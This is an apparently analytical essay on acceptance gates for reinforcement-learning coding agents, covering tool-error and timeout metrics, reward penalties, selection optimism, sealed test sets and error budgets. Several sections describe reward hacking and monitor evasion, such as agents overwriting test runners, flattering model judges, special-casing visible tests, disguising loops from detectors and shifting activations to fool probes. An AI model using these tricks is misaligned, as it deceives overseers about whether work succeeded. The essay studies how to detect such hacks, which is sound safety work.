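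Selection may have inflated the larger figures. Raoof and colleagues trained eight versions of the agent on different problem sets and highlighted the best. The other seven scored between 21.0% and 28.7% on the 100-task subset, and several were no better than the incumbent. A gate would test the best version on tasks that were not used to choose it.

The team also compared three near-replicates of the winning run. Their average scores differed by about 1.6 points on the core benchmarks and 2.0 points on the others, so the gain is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, one checkpoint came from a different step, and the paper says another had a different learning rate, although its listed rate matches the one on the released model's card. These differences matter when judging the training method, but much less when making a decision about this checkpoint.

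The choice of incumbent matters more. The same project has an 8-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate 100,000 recorded episodes. It solved 38.9% of the full SWE-bench Verified, compared with 31.9% for the reinforcement-learning checkpoint. A team already using the imitation model to repair software would reject the candidate on success rate alone.

### Tool errors

The candidate made more tool errors by most measures, as the following table shows. The last two rows are calculated from the published averages.

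| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors per episode | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| Tool errors per response | 31.6% | 35.8% |
| Tool errors per call | 18.8% | 21.5% |
| Tool errors per solved episode | 31 | 27 |

The paper describes the second row as an error rate per call, but the figures match the number of errors divided by the number of tool *responses*. There were fewer responses than calls, presumably because one response can cover several commands. The rate rises with either denominator. Only the last row improves, and it would barely change if it were calculated with the 23.7% and 35.7% success rates.

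These figures come without standard errors. If every response were independent, the 4.1-point increase per response would have a standard error of about 0.8 and an upper bound of 5.5 points. Errors probably cluster in difficult episodes, which would make the real bound higher. The candidate would therefore fail a gate with a 5-point margin, even though the measured increase is below 5 points.

A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't separate malformed calls from commands that ran and failed, which need different margins.

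### Exploration or reward hacking?

Raoof and colleagues interpret the extra errors as a by-product of exploration. After training, the agent made 31% more calls, took 53 turns per episode instead of 40, and used self-correcting phrases almost twice as often. Its explicit thinking more than doubled, but only to 65 tokens out of about 6,500 per episode. They give three reasons to think this is a real change in ability and not a trick.

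An agent gaming a brittle parser would make fewer broken calls, and this one made more, which is a good argument against that kind of hack. The increase is little evidence against exploiting a weakness in the tests, because an agent can make many errors before it does so. It also doesn't distinguish exploring from looping, since an agent that keeps repeating a bad command also makes more calls and more errors.

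Second, they argue that the extra errors mostly come from making more calls, and the arithmetic supports this. At the old error rate, 31% more calls would have raised the count from 5.9 to about 7.7. The remaining 1.1 errors, more than a third of the increase, come from a higher error rate. The agent became somewhat less reliable per call, or it started attempting things that fail more often.

The third reason is that `mark_task_complete`, the call that declares a task finished, rose from 1.9% to 3.0% of all calls. The team considers this inconsistent with ending early to collect a formatting reward, but quitting early would also raise this share because the agent would make fewer other calls. The evidence against early quitting is that episodes got longer.

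Completion calls rose from about 0.6 to 1.2 per episode, but an increase in finished episodes may explain the rise. The published scores imply that the share of episodes that finished also roughly doubled.

The 18 newly solved tasks are better evidence than any of the three reasons. Exploiting a flaw peculiar to the pymethods2test tests would not help on SWE-bench Verified, whose tests come from elsewhere. But a general habit of looking for answers could carry over. *Maco-RL* found agents recovering finished code from version history on this benchmark, and an agent that looks around more has more chances to find it. Checking the logs of those 18 tasks for this could be done in an afternoon.

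### Unfinished episodes

Among episodes that produced a score, average success fell from 0.652 to 0.541. Over all episodes it rose from 0.19 to 0.33. Dividing the second score by the first gives the share that finished:

$$\frac{0.19}{0.652} \approx 29\% \qquad \frac{0.33}{0.541} \approx 61\%$$

The share of unfinished episodes therefore fell from about 71% to 39%, so the candidate passes the timeout guardrail by a wide margin. If the evaluation had excluded unfinished episodes, the candidate would have shown an 11-point loss and been rejected.

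The team's explanation is that the candidate finished attempts that the incumbent had let time out, and that these were harder. In 100 episodes, the incumbent finished 29 and solved 19, while the candidate finished 61 and solved 33. If the candidate did equally well on the original 29, it solved 14 of the additional 32, or 44%. That is well below the incumbent's 65%, which is consistent with the additional attempts being harder. Only task-by-task results could show whether the candidate also got worse at tasks the incumbent could already finish, but a single regression in 100 tasks makes a large decline unlikely.

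It is still odd that an agent that takes more turns and writes more text should run out of time less often. The unfinished group includes errors as well as timeouts, so part of the improvement could come from fewer crashes. Different test conditions could also explain part of it. A chart for the project's second run shows that the starting checkpoint was evaluated months before training. If the 19% comes from a similarly old evaluation, busier servers or a different software version might account for some of the incumbent's unfinished episodes. Rerunning both checkpoints side by side would settle this.

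Grading unfinished work could also shrink the gain. In *SWE-Master*, about 24% of cut-off episodes had already fixed the bug. If the same were true for both checkpoints here, the scores would be about 36% and 42%, and the gain would be 6 points instead of 14. More than half of the candidate's advantage would then come from submitting work on time rather than finding more fixes, though users would still benefit.

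### The collapse

On the training problems, the average reward started at 0.47, peaked at about 0.51 near step 35, and ended at about 0.14. By then roughly 80% of episodes were timing out. The agent took more turns and reasoned at greater length, but made fewer tool calls.

Episodes that timed out earned zero, so the one-fifth that finished must have averaged about 0.7. A chart that left out timeouts would therefore have made the agent look healthy throughout the collapse.

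Raoof and colleagues attribute the collapse to the same pressure that produced the gains. They argue that when the reward is middling and hard to improve, working harder on a problem increases it, and the policy eventually took this too far. They didn't test this against other explanations. The run used a constant learning rate and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training could also use episodes from policies up to 16 steps old, a third of the length of the run, so the zero reward for timeouts may have affected the policy late. But the second run used the same settings, produced almost five times as many recorded episodes and didn't collapse, so the settings can't be the whole explanation.

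According to the paper, the released checkpoint, from step 45, comes from before the collapse. It can't have been long before, because the reward had peaked ten steps earlier and the run ended three steps later. Someone choosing by the training curve would have taken a checkpoint from around step 35. The held-out test is the only good reason to trust the step 45 checkpoint, and it allowed twice the benchmark's usual time limit, up to two hours. A team whose users will wait only half an hour should repeat the test with that limit.

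### Two missing measures

The paper reports no loop rate, though its descriptions of the agent show why one is needed. The main text says that training replaced "loops of thinking and exploratory" tool calls with a compact routine of exploring, patching and submitting. The appendix says that the agent became more exploratory, with longer episodes and more calls. Both could be true if the agent repeated itself less and tried more new things, but call counts can't show whether it did. *Long-MDR* warns that a collapsed policy can keep producing long episodes and many tool calls while following nearly the same strategy each time. Measuring the loop rate would take little work, since a loop detector could run on the existing logs. According to Harbor's *Terminus-2* documentation page, the harness automatically saves a step-by-step record of every episode.

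The paper also includes no verdicts from a second verifier on the same episodes, so nobody can calculate an overclaim rate. The nearest substitute is GPT-5's comparison of 30 pairs of episodes, where each pair has one attempt at a task from before training and one attempt at the same task from after. GPT-5 preferred the later attempt in 25 pairs.

Those preferences don't measure task success. The judge chose the better of two attempts, and both could have failed. Only 19 of the 100 tasks changed result, so if the 30 pairs were typical, about six of them involved a change between failure and success. Most of the 25 preferences must then rest on something else, such as apparent thoroughness. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for the preference rate is roughly 65% to 94%.

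The gate requires checking the candidate's passing patches, about 100 from 300 episodes, with a stronger test suite or a human reader. The incumbent's 57 or so passing patches need a similar check.

### A smoother run with less to show

The second run used the same starting checkpoint and settings but a different set of problems, based on freelance jobs. Its reward rose almost continuously from 0.54 to 0.73, and its timeout rate stayed between 18% and 36%. The agent took 11% fewer turns, made 8% fewer calls and used 59% fewer phrases of self-correction.

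The second run had the better-looking training curve, but its checkpoint has the weaker case for acceptance. On a benchmark of financial research questions, success rose from 17.3% to 22.4% over 156 episodes. Even if the episodes were independent, the standard error would be about 4.5 points and the lower bound on the gain about −2 points. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, and two evaluations of the first run's released checkpoint gave scores about 11 points apart. On the 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the second run's checkpoint scored 22.3%, slightly below the incumbent's 23.7%.

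The trained agent's shorter episodes may still be a real improvement. GPT-5 preferred the trained agent in 22 of 30 pairs and described the original as stuck in loops of malformed tool arguments. In one example, the trained agent took 12 turns where the original took 113. But GPT-5 also noted that the trained agent "avoided EDGAR API usage", meaning it didn't query the US database of company filings. An agent can reduce its tool errors by giving up on a difficult tool, as Yu's agent did with restricted tools.

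Average reward can rise smoothly while the agent fails completely. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes an agent trained to make slides, whose average reward climbed from about −0.95 to −0.1 over some 400 steps. By the end, it was repeatedly calling a tool that reviewed the slides, always reported success and changed nothing. Every call was valid, so an invalid-action count would have missed the problem, but a loop detector would have flagged it after a few calls.

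### The verdict

| Measure | Step-45 checkpoint | Collapsed policy | Second run's checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out success | Clear gain | Not published | Inconclusive |
| Invalid actions | More errors per episode and per call | Fewer errors per episode, in training | Not published |
| Loops | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Unfinished episodes | 71% down to 39% | About 80% timeouts, in training | About 58% down to 55% |
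| Verifier disagreement | Not published | Not published | Not published |

If the gate counts any unmeasured check as failed, none of the three can replace the incumbent yet. If loops and verifier disagreement were measured and fell within their margins, a gate with no margin for tool errors would still reject the step-45 checkpoint, although the checkpoint solves far more tasks and finishes twice as many. A 5-point margin on errors per response would also reject it, because the upper bound exceeds 5 points. A 10-point margin would probably accept it.

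A ten-point margin is defensible if most of the errors are harmless failed commands in a sandbox, but far too loose if they are malformed calls. Nobody can choose the margin fairly for this candidate now that the result is known. A team planning a similar run could use these figures to set a separate margin for each kind of error before training starts.

The collapsed policy would fail the gate with any sensible margins. Its held-out score isn't known, but its reward on one-function problems dropped from 0.47 to 0.14, so it is very unlikely to have become better at repairing real repositories. The gate would have to reject it on success and timeouts, because its errors per episode were falling. On errors alone, it might have looked better than the checkpoint worth keeping.

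## What happens when the gate's own measures are optimised

The OpenThoughts agent earned no reward for avoiding tool errors, so its error rates were a fair sign of how it behaved. A team that sees such rates rise can penalise errors in the next training run or keep submitting new checkpoints until one passes the gate. Either approach may produce a better agent, but it also makes passing the gate weaker evidence that the agent is better.

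### Three ways to put a guardrail into the reward

A *fixed penalty* deducts a set amount for every bad action. Suppose solving a task earns a reward of 1 and each invalid call deducts 0.05. An exploratory command that fails half the time then loses 0.025 on average, so it is worth trying only if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. With a penalty of 0.5, it would have to raise that chance by more than 25 points, and the agent would mostly stop exploring. Nobody knows the right penalty in advance, and it changes as the agent improves.

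A *constraint* replaces the price with a limit. The team asks for the highest success rate $S$ that keeps invalid calls per episode, $I$, at or below some number $b$. Training then maximises

$$S - \lambda\,(I - b)$$

and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ after each round:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(I - b)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. If the limit is 0.5 invalid calls per episode, the agent makes 0.8 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the multiplier grows by 0.03 each round until the agent improves. Once $I$ drops below the limit, the multiplier shrinks again.

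A limit is easier to justify than a weight, but the shrinking multiplier tends to let the policy settle right at the limit. If the training limit equals the incumbent's rate plus the gate's margin, the candidate ends up at the edge of that margin, where the gate's test passes it only 5% of the time. The training limit therefore has to be well below the gate's.

Both methods charge for bad actions whether or not the agent solves the task. Adding behavioural terms independently of correctness is what let the search agent in Verma gain reward while losing accuracy. Verma's answer is a *correctness-gated reward* (no relation to the acceptance gate):

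$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $B$ is the weighted sum of the same behavioural terms as before, the credit for grounding minus the penalties. The factor in front of $B$ depends on how good the answer is:

| $F_1$ | $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.731 |

In the earlier example, a policy raises its grounding from 0.5 to 0.9, with grounding weighted at 0.5, while $F_1$ drops by 0.07. The additive reward rises by 0.13. If $F_1$ drops from 0.27 to 0.20 and nothing else changes, the gated reward falls by about 0.06, so training no longer favours the change.

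The model can still trade some correctness for behavioural points when its answer is partly right. With the same weight, an answer with an $F_1$ of 0.8 and full grounding scores about 1.08, while a perfect answer with no grounding scores 1.00. Verma's conclusion that the model can no longer make this trade is true only of completely wrong answers.

The factor has a second side effect, because it multiplies the penalties as well as the credit. A wrong answer scores 0 whether the agent made forty malformed calls or a single clean search. Agents stuck in loops often fail their tasks, so this reward doesn't penalise looping in many of the episodes that the loop guardrail is meant to catch. In successful episodes, the penalties can be too heavy. If $B$ falls below about −1.37, a perfect answer scores less than the 0 given to a wrong one, so the total penalty needs a cap.

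The method also fails when almost no answer is right. If $F_1$ is zero on nearly every attempt, the factor is zero too, and the policy gets no signal about either correctness or behaviour. Verma recommends starting from a model already trained on worked examples, giving partial credit, or beginning with easier tasks.

A simpler version switches the behavioural terms fully on or off. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, use this version to train a judge that looks up evidence with tools before choosing the better of two responses. The judge gets credit for picking suitable tools only when its final choice is right. Verma prefers a smooth factor, partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but this reason is weak because GRPO never differentiates the reward. A better reason is that a smooth factor lets a nearly correct answer earn some reward for good behaviour. This matters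 when answers are scored with $F_1$, which allows partial credit, but not when the judge chooses between two options.

| Method | What the team sets | Cost of forty malformed calls in a failed episode | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | A price | Forty times the price | The right price is unknown and changes |
| Constraint | A limit | Forty times the current multiplier | The policy settles at the limit |
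| Correctness-gated reward | Several weights | Nothing | No pressure on failed episodes |

Verma's comparisons give some support for linking behaviour to correctness. A version that multiplied the behavioural terms by a constant did worse than one with no gating, which suggests that just shrinking those terms doesn't help. Verma provides less evidence that penalties reduce loops. The agent spammed searches when all the behavioural terms were removed, so the terms seem to help as a group, but the planned run removing only the penalty for repeated queries had not yet started.

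### What the penalty does to the measurement

If a penalty works, users get an agent that wastes fewer calls, which may well be worth having. But the gate's measure is then no longer independent evidence, because the agent may now make errors that the counter doesn't detect.

The loop detector described earlier looks for repeated blocks of identical steps, so it misses loops in which the agent adds a different comment to each copy of a failing command. Suppose a tenth of an agent's loops include such comments before training. A training penalty based on this detector applies only to the other nine tenths, so training favours the commented loops. The measured loop rate can then drop to almost nothing while the agent gets stuck as often as before, and a gate that uses the same detector will record an improvement.

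### Training against a monitor

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) warned in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour rather than stop it.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied when this happens. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in three environments, each with a known loophole:

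- In a coding environment, the model could overwrite the function that ran the tests.
- In a medical chat, it could agree with a patient's mistaken guess at the diagnosis.
- When writing biographies, it could invent facts to look more detailed.

Each experiment ran ten times with different random seeds. Two kinds of monitor were used to detect hacking: a *probe*, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a much larger language model acting as judge. In the basic set-up, answers the monitor flagged lost reward.

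In most runs in the coding environment, the model learned to hack anyway. With the judge as monitor, more hacked answers included reassuring additions. Explanations after the code appeared in 29% of hacks, up from 5% in unmonitored runs, and printed lists of labelled test cases in 21%, also up from 5%. Both features correlated with more mistakes by the judge, but only very weakly (about −0.03), so no single trick explains the judge's failure. With the probe as monitor, the model first produced hacks that the probe had always been poor at spotting. Once hacking was common, the model's internal activations also shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score.

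Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that had been as accurate or more accurate before training. Random errors give the policy no pattern to learn. The team estimated that, against the 90% monitor, a hack earned an average reward of about 0.8, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25. All the language-model judges scored about the same before training, but some performed much better than others once a policy was training against them.

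Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also led to more evasion. When the penalty was twice the reward for correct code and rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated into producing only wrong answers. Dropping flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them stopped the shift in activations under the probe, though the model still hacked in ways the probe missed. It brought no benefit with the judge.

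Hacking was also less common on easier problems. Without any monitor, the model learned to hack in every run on the standard coding problems, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, probably because it could earn more reward there without hacking.

The team then combined these lessons in the other two environments. In the medical chat, the improved probe and judge each cut hacking by more than 22 points compared with no monitor, with little or no loss of performance. For biographies, the improved judge cut it by 86 points and the improved probe by only 9. The experiments used one small model, which answered without writing out its reasoning, and tested loopholes the researchers already understood, so a larger agent in a messier environment could behave differently.

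These results suggest treating the gate's measures differently from one another. A parser that rejects calls with a missing bracket is hard to exploit, so penalising malformed calls is fairly safe, as long as the team also checks that the agent hasn't just stopped using its tools. Loop detectors miss more cases. A team could penalise exact repetition during training and use a different detector only in the gate, to check whether each step returned new information.

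Keeping the reference verifier out of the reward may not be enough to keep it independent. In three of the coding runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges, which the policy had never trained against, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. Using a different language-model judge at the gate would have restored little of the lost accuracy. Running the original tests where the model couldn't overwrite them would have exposed the hack directly.

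### Trying many candidates

The second problem arises even when no measure enters the reward. Suppose a team submits twenty candidates that meet every guardrail easily but are no better than the incumbent. Each has a 5% chance of passing the test for higher success. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

If each measured gain has a standard error of 2 points, the best of the twenty candidates will on average look about 3.7 points better than the incumbent. The score that led a team to choose a candidate tends to overstate how good it is, an effect called *selection optimism*. Testing all twenty on the same tasks reduces the effect because their errors are partly shared, but doesn't remove it.

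Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 training runs, each with 10 to 31 saved checkpoints. They split the test questions into random halves, picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both. The selected checkpoint was ahead by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34). Almost all of the apparent gain came from choosing and scoring on the same questions.

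In 60 of the runs, all on mathematics, increasing the selection set from 32 examples to a little over 300 raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on independent questions by 0.32 points. Even then, the chosen checkpoint beat the final one by only 0.01 points on average.

Those models learned by imitating examples, and with that kind of training the last checkpoint is usually a sensible default. In reinforcement learning the last checkpoint may be badly degraded, as it was in the OpenThoughts run, and choosing an earlier one can then bring a large and real gain. But the size of that gain still has to be measured on tasks that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

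A test set can also become less reliable as a project uses it repeatedly. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) compared six systems that answer business questions by querying a database. Lee used 80 validation tasks repeatedly during development, then ran every system once on 80 test tasks. Five of the six scored lower on the test tasks than on the validation tasks, and the main system's score fell by 20 points.

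Reuse probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because a larger model that Lee had only prompted, with no rules or thresholds to tune, also fell by 17.5 points. The test tasks were probably harder or of a different mix. Lee had also removed some rules from the main system just before the test, which was likely to lower its score.

A better sign of over-tuning comes from a component that decided when to abstain or pass a question to a larger model. Lee chose its threshold on the validation tasks, where the component raised the main system's score from 72.5% to 73.8%. On the test, it lowered the score from 56.2% to 53.7%. With 80 tasks, though, those differences are one task gained and two lost.

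### A sealed set and fresh tasks

The simplest remedy is to keep some tasks for a single use:

1. Before training, divide the tasks into a selection set and a sealed set, with whole families on one side or the other.
2. Use only the selection set to compare checkpoints, tune settings and investigate failures.
3. Choose one candidate and fix the margins and evaluation scripts.
4. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the sealed set once.
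5. Retire the sealed set, whatever the result.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, followed the early steps while improving software that writes verifiers. Over 32 rounds, they tried one edit at a time and kept the four that raised agreement with official verdicts on validation tasks, holding back the test tasks. However, their published scores for two of the benchmarks come from the tasks used in development, so they may be somewhat inflated. The scores for two others are less prone to this because the team added those benchmarks after settling the design.

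A sealed set works only if nobody has used it to make decisions. Lee found that five phrases in the main system's hand-written word list matched no development or validation questions but matched 16 test tasks, which made up one entire category. Lee deleted the phrases before running the test and disclosed the problem, but notes that deleting them couldn't undo other design choices the same knowledge might have influenced. Access controls on the sealed tasks protect them better than a promise not to look.

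The other obvious remedy is to collect fresh tasks for every formal test. They may be harder or easier than the last batch, which is another reason to rerun the incumbent alongside the candidate. This requires a steady supply of tasks that resemble the agent's real work. New tasks from a faulty source will have the same faults, as with the loose specifications in Tan's proof-checking experiment. Fresh tasks also don't repair a measure that the policy has learned to evade, since an agent that disguises its loops will do so on new tasks too.

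### Limiting what the test reveals

Held-out tasks stay useful for longer if each test reveals less about them. In *The Reusable Holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) put software between the analyst and the held-out data. When the analyst asks for an average, such as a success rate, the software computes it on both the selection set and the holdout. If the two figures are close, it returns the selection-set figure, which the analyst could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts from a budget. Once the budget runs out, the analyst needs a new holdout.

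The method therefore allows many queries to the holdout, provided few of them expose overfitting. It assumes that the tasks are drawn independently from one population and that nobody can access the holdout any other way. The noise has to hide the influence of any single task, so the method works better with thousands of tasks than with a few hundred.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a stricter rule for competition leaderboards, under which a new submission changes the displayed score only if it beats the previous best by at least a set step. With a step of 1 point and a best score of 40%, a submission that scores 40.6% leaves the board unchanged, while one that scores 41.3% moves it to 41%. The error in the displayed best score then grows very slowly with the number of submissions. The method relies on the same assumptions about the tasks and access to them, and it protects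 only the best score, not the guardrails.

The same reasoning applies to an acceptance gate that reports only "accepted" or "rejected". After a rejection, the team knows only that its candidate failed, so its next choice can't depend on the details of the test results. A string of rejections therefore leaves the team in much the same position as if it had listed all its candidates in advance, and ordinary corrections for multiple tests apply. If the gate also reports five measurements and a list of failed tasks, the team can start fitting its next candidate to that test set.

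Engineers do need details to fix a bad model. They can get them from the selection set, where overfitting does less damage.

### Sharing out the error rate

Even with limited feedback, a team can pass the gate by trying repeatedly, so the gate needs a total error budget across attempts. *SGM* (2025) does this for systems that modify themselves. Each test uses part of a fixed budget, which bounds the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement.

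If a team knows it will make at most ten attempts, it can test each at 0.5%, for a total of 5%. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses a schedule with no fixed end. The $k$th test may use

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta_0}{3.39\,k\,\log^2(k+1)}$$

where $\delta_0$ is the total and 3.39 is the constant that makes the shares sum to it. For a total of 5%, an ordinary one-sided test would need these results:

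| Attempt | Error allowed | Standard errors by which each result must clear its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.07% | 1.87 |
| 2 | 0.61% | 2.51 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 2.80 |
| 10 | 0.026% | 3.47 |

Because the gate requires all five measures to pass, each can be tested using the full share for that attempt. In the earlier worked example, the gain in held-out success was 3.3 standard errors above zero, which would be enough to pass up to the seventh attempt. Verifier disagreement was only 2.0 standard errors inside its margin, so it would pass on the first attempt and fail on the second. Late attempts need much larger tests, so a team has good reason to weed out weak candidates before submitting them.

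Sengupta's tests also stay valid if the team looks at the results after every batch of episodes and stops when it likes, though their error bars are wider than an ordinary test's at any given sample size. Checking an ordinary two-sided 5% test at five evenly spaced points raises its error rate to about 14%.

The budget holds only if each test is valid given everything that came before. Reusing the same tasks while showing the team detailed results breaks that condition. The team can meet it by using fresh tasks for every attempt or, at least until the first acceptance, by reusing a sealed set that returns only accept-or-reject feedback. After that acceptance, the team should replace the sealed tasks.

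Sengupta's acceptance rule allows the lower bound on the gain to fall slightly below zero, so a series of accepted changes could gradually make the system worse. The changes affect an agent's instructions and software while the underlying model stays frozen. Sengupta doesn't claim to prove that the whole self-modifying loop is safe. The live coding experiments left out the gate because it was too slow, so their gains of four and five tasks out of 52 are not evidence that it works.

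A bound on the chance of any mistake is strict, and a team that can easily restore the old model may accept a looser bound. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) limits the expected share of acceptances that are false. This addresses the earlier example, in which 43% of accepted candidates were bad.

In this setting, a generator makes successive proposals, a lightweight verifier scores each one, and a resource-intensive reference check is available only for past runs. The method compares each new score with the scores of past proposals that the reference check rejected. The result is an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 if the new proposal is wrong and so reaches 20 no more than one time in twenty. With 50 rounds and a target of 10%, the first acceptance would normally require an e-value of 500. This threshold is very cautious,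 so the method uses a second set of labelled runs to find how far it can safely relax it.

Hegazy and colleagues tested it on a simulation in which the verifier gradually came to favour wrong answers. False acceptances averaged 8.2%, against a target of 10%. They also applied it to protein design, with 300 labelled runs for each of two generators.

Within a run, the generator may adapt to the verifier in any way, but the new run must be statistically similar to the labelled runs. For an acceptance gate, a "run" would be an entire campaign of successive candidates. Few teams have hundreds of campaigns with reference verdicts, and a team that changes its training method can no longer assume that the next campaign will resemble its old ones.

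## Which failures the gate catches and which it misses

An error budget limits the mistakes a gate makes by chance, but the gate will still miss any failure that none of the five measures records, however many episodes the team runs.

The table lists the expected effect of seven common failures on each measure. These expectations are based on how each measure works, not on measured detection rates. "Success" is the training verifier's verdict on held-out tasks. A dash means there is no particular reason to expect a change, and bold type marks a change that should block the candidate.

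| Failure | Success | Invalid actions | Loops | Timeouts | Verifier disagreement | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer leakage | Falsely up | – | – | – | – | The copied answer is correct, so both verifiers pass it |
| Flattery of a model judge | Falsely up | – | – | – | **Up** | A reference that runs the code or checks the facts ignores praise |
| Stalling | **Flat or down** | – | – | **Up** | – | The agent uses up its limit without answering |
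| Tool spamming | **Flat** | – | **Up** | Sometimes up | – | The extra calls return nothing new |
| Malformed output | **Down** | **Up** | – | – | Sometimes up | The harness can't parse the calls, and a strict verifier may fail a right answer that a lenient one passes |
| Special-casing of visible tests | Falsely up | – | – | – | **Up** | Hidden tests use inputs that the code doesn't recognise |
| Narrow overfitting | **Flat or down** | Sometimes up | – | – | – | The new skill works only on tasks or tools like those in training |

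An agent special-cases visible tests when it writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without computing anything.

In four of the seven rows, success stays flat or falls, so the gate would reject the candidate even without guardrails. For these failures, the guardrails matter only when training has also produced a real gain in success. For example, an agent might learn to repair six more bugs in every hundred but also start sending forty near-identical searches on the ones it can't repair.

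Flattery and special-casing are more dangerous because they raise the measured success rate, and only verifier disagreement should reveal them. Even that requires the reference verifier to use different evidence, since the same flattery may mislead two model judges. Leaked answers, like the cached results that Wahi's agents copied, get past all five measures unless the team has closed the leak in the test environment, in which case the success rate should fall.

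### A hack that moves no guardrail

Suppose an accounting program crashes when it reads a damaged invoice, and the task is to fix it. The agent opens the file, wraps the function in a block that catches every error and returns nothing, runs the tests and submits. That takes four valid calls and less than a minute. The training tests check that the program doesn't crash on three damaged invoices, and the reference suite checks the same thing on fifty more. Both verifiers pass the patch, but the program now silently drops invoices it should have reported.

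If, in every 100 tasks, the candidate does this on 8 that the incumbent failed, success rises by 8 points under both verifiers. The guardrail metrics may even improve, because a quick trick replaces long attempts that used to loop or time out.

A person reading the patch could see the problem. If the candidate solves 40 tasks honestly and passes 8 this way, one pass in six is false. A random sample of 20 passing episodes then contains at least one false pass with probability

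$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{20} \approx 97\%$$

A small audit is good at finding common tricks but often misses rare ones. If only one pass in a hundred is false, the audit's chance of finding a false pass drops to 18%.

### A hacking policy that solved more puzzles

An experiment on Wordle, a game in which the player has six guesses at a hidden word, closely resembles this invented case. After each guess, a green tile marks a correct letter in the right place and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong place. Roussel (2026), in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, trained a half-billion-parameter model to play with a closed list of 156 words. The flawed reward gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones. A separate "graded truth" score gave more credit the sooner the model solved the puzzle.

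Roussel certified a policy as hacking if its flawed reward rose and its graded score fell, compared with the model from which all the policies started. The most interesting certified policy collected yellow tiles for the first few turns and then played to win. Both models played the same 200 secret words:

| | Starting model | Hacking policy |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | 0.390 | 0.527 |
| Games solved | 53.0% | 64.5% |
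| Games unsolved | 47.0% | 35.5% |
| Average turns | 5.01 | 5.35 |
| Graded truth | 0.245 | 0.207 |

This policy passes if the gate counts solved games as success. Even without pairing, the gain of 11.5 points has a standard error of about 4.9 and a lower bound of +3.5. The software let the model choose only listed words it hadn't already guessed, so invalid actions and exact repeats were impossible. Fewer games ran out of turns. Two verifiers that both check whether the player found the word would always agree.

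Here the definition of success matters more than the guardrails. A gate that measured success by the graded score would have rejected the policy. A guardrail on wasted guesses might also have rejected it, because a consistency score, which apparently measures how well guesses fit the clues so far, fell from 0.528 to 0.412.

The evidence that this policy is worse is weaker than it appears in the table. Roussel gives no standard error for the drop of 0.038 in graded truth, and the policy beat the starting model on about as many words (36%) as it lost on (35%). An earlier candidate had passed certification with a drop of 0.051. When Roussel trained it twice more and tested it on shared words, the changes were −0.002 and +0.002, so Roussel withdrew the certification. The later policy has not been retrained independently. An accidental rerun reproduced it exactly, which confirms that the code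 is repeatable but does not test other random seeds.

### The hacks that failed to emerge

Roussel had planned to let reinforcement learning discover the hacks, but seven attempts with GRPO failed. In the early attempts, exploiting the reward earned only about 0.03 or 0.04 more reward than playing well, and the policies mostly became better players. The policies from the third and fourth attempts solved 66.5% and 68% of their games, compared with 57.5% for the starting model in that round of tests.

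In the sixth attempt, Roussel added up the reward over all turns, so dragging out a game could earn about 3.3, compared with about 2.0 for a quick solution. Around the 80th training group, the average game reached the full six turns. By the 100th, the average had fallen back to 3.75 turns and the hack had disappeared. In the seventh attempt, Roussel removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the hack did not return.

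Roussel wrote a program that farmed yellow tiles and trained the model to imitate it. All the certified hacking policies came from imitation and exploited the same reward. A policy that discovers its own exploit may behave differently, so a detector that catches these imitated hacks could still miss it.

### Looking for hacks in old logs

Roussel also asked whether anyone could spot the hacking policies without running them, using 2,000 games already played by a well-behaved policy. The method gives each logged game a weight, which is the probability that the new policy would have made those guesses divided by the probability that the old one would:

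$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t)}$$

A weighted average of the logged rewards then estimates the new policy's reward. This works only if many games carry some weight. The *effective sample size*, as a share of the $n$ logged games, is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{n\sum w^2}$$

If two games out of 2,000 shared all the weight equally, the ESS would be 0.001. Roussel treated any estimate with an ESS below 0.05 as unreliable. Roussel also recorded how often each policy chose words that the old policy would almost never choose.

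| Policy | ESS | Share of very unlikely words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Sixth GRPO attempt, no hack | 0.48 | 0.02 |
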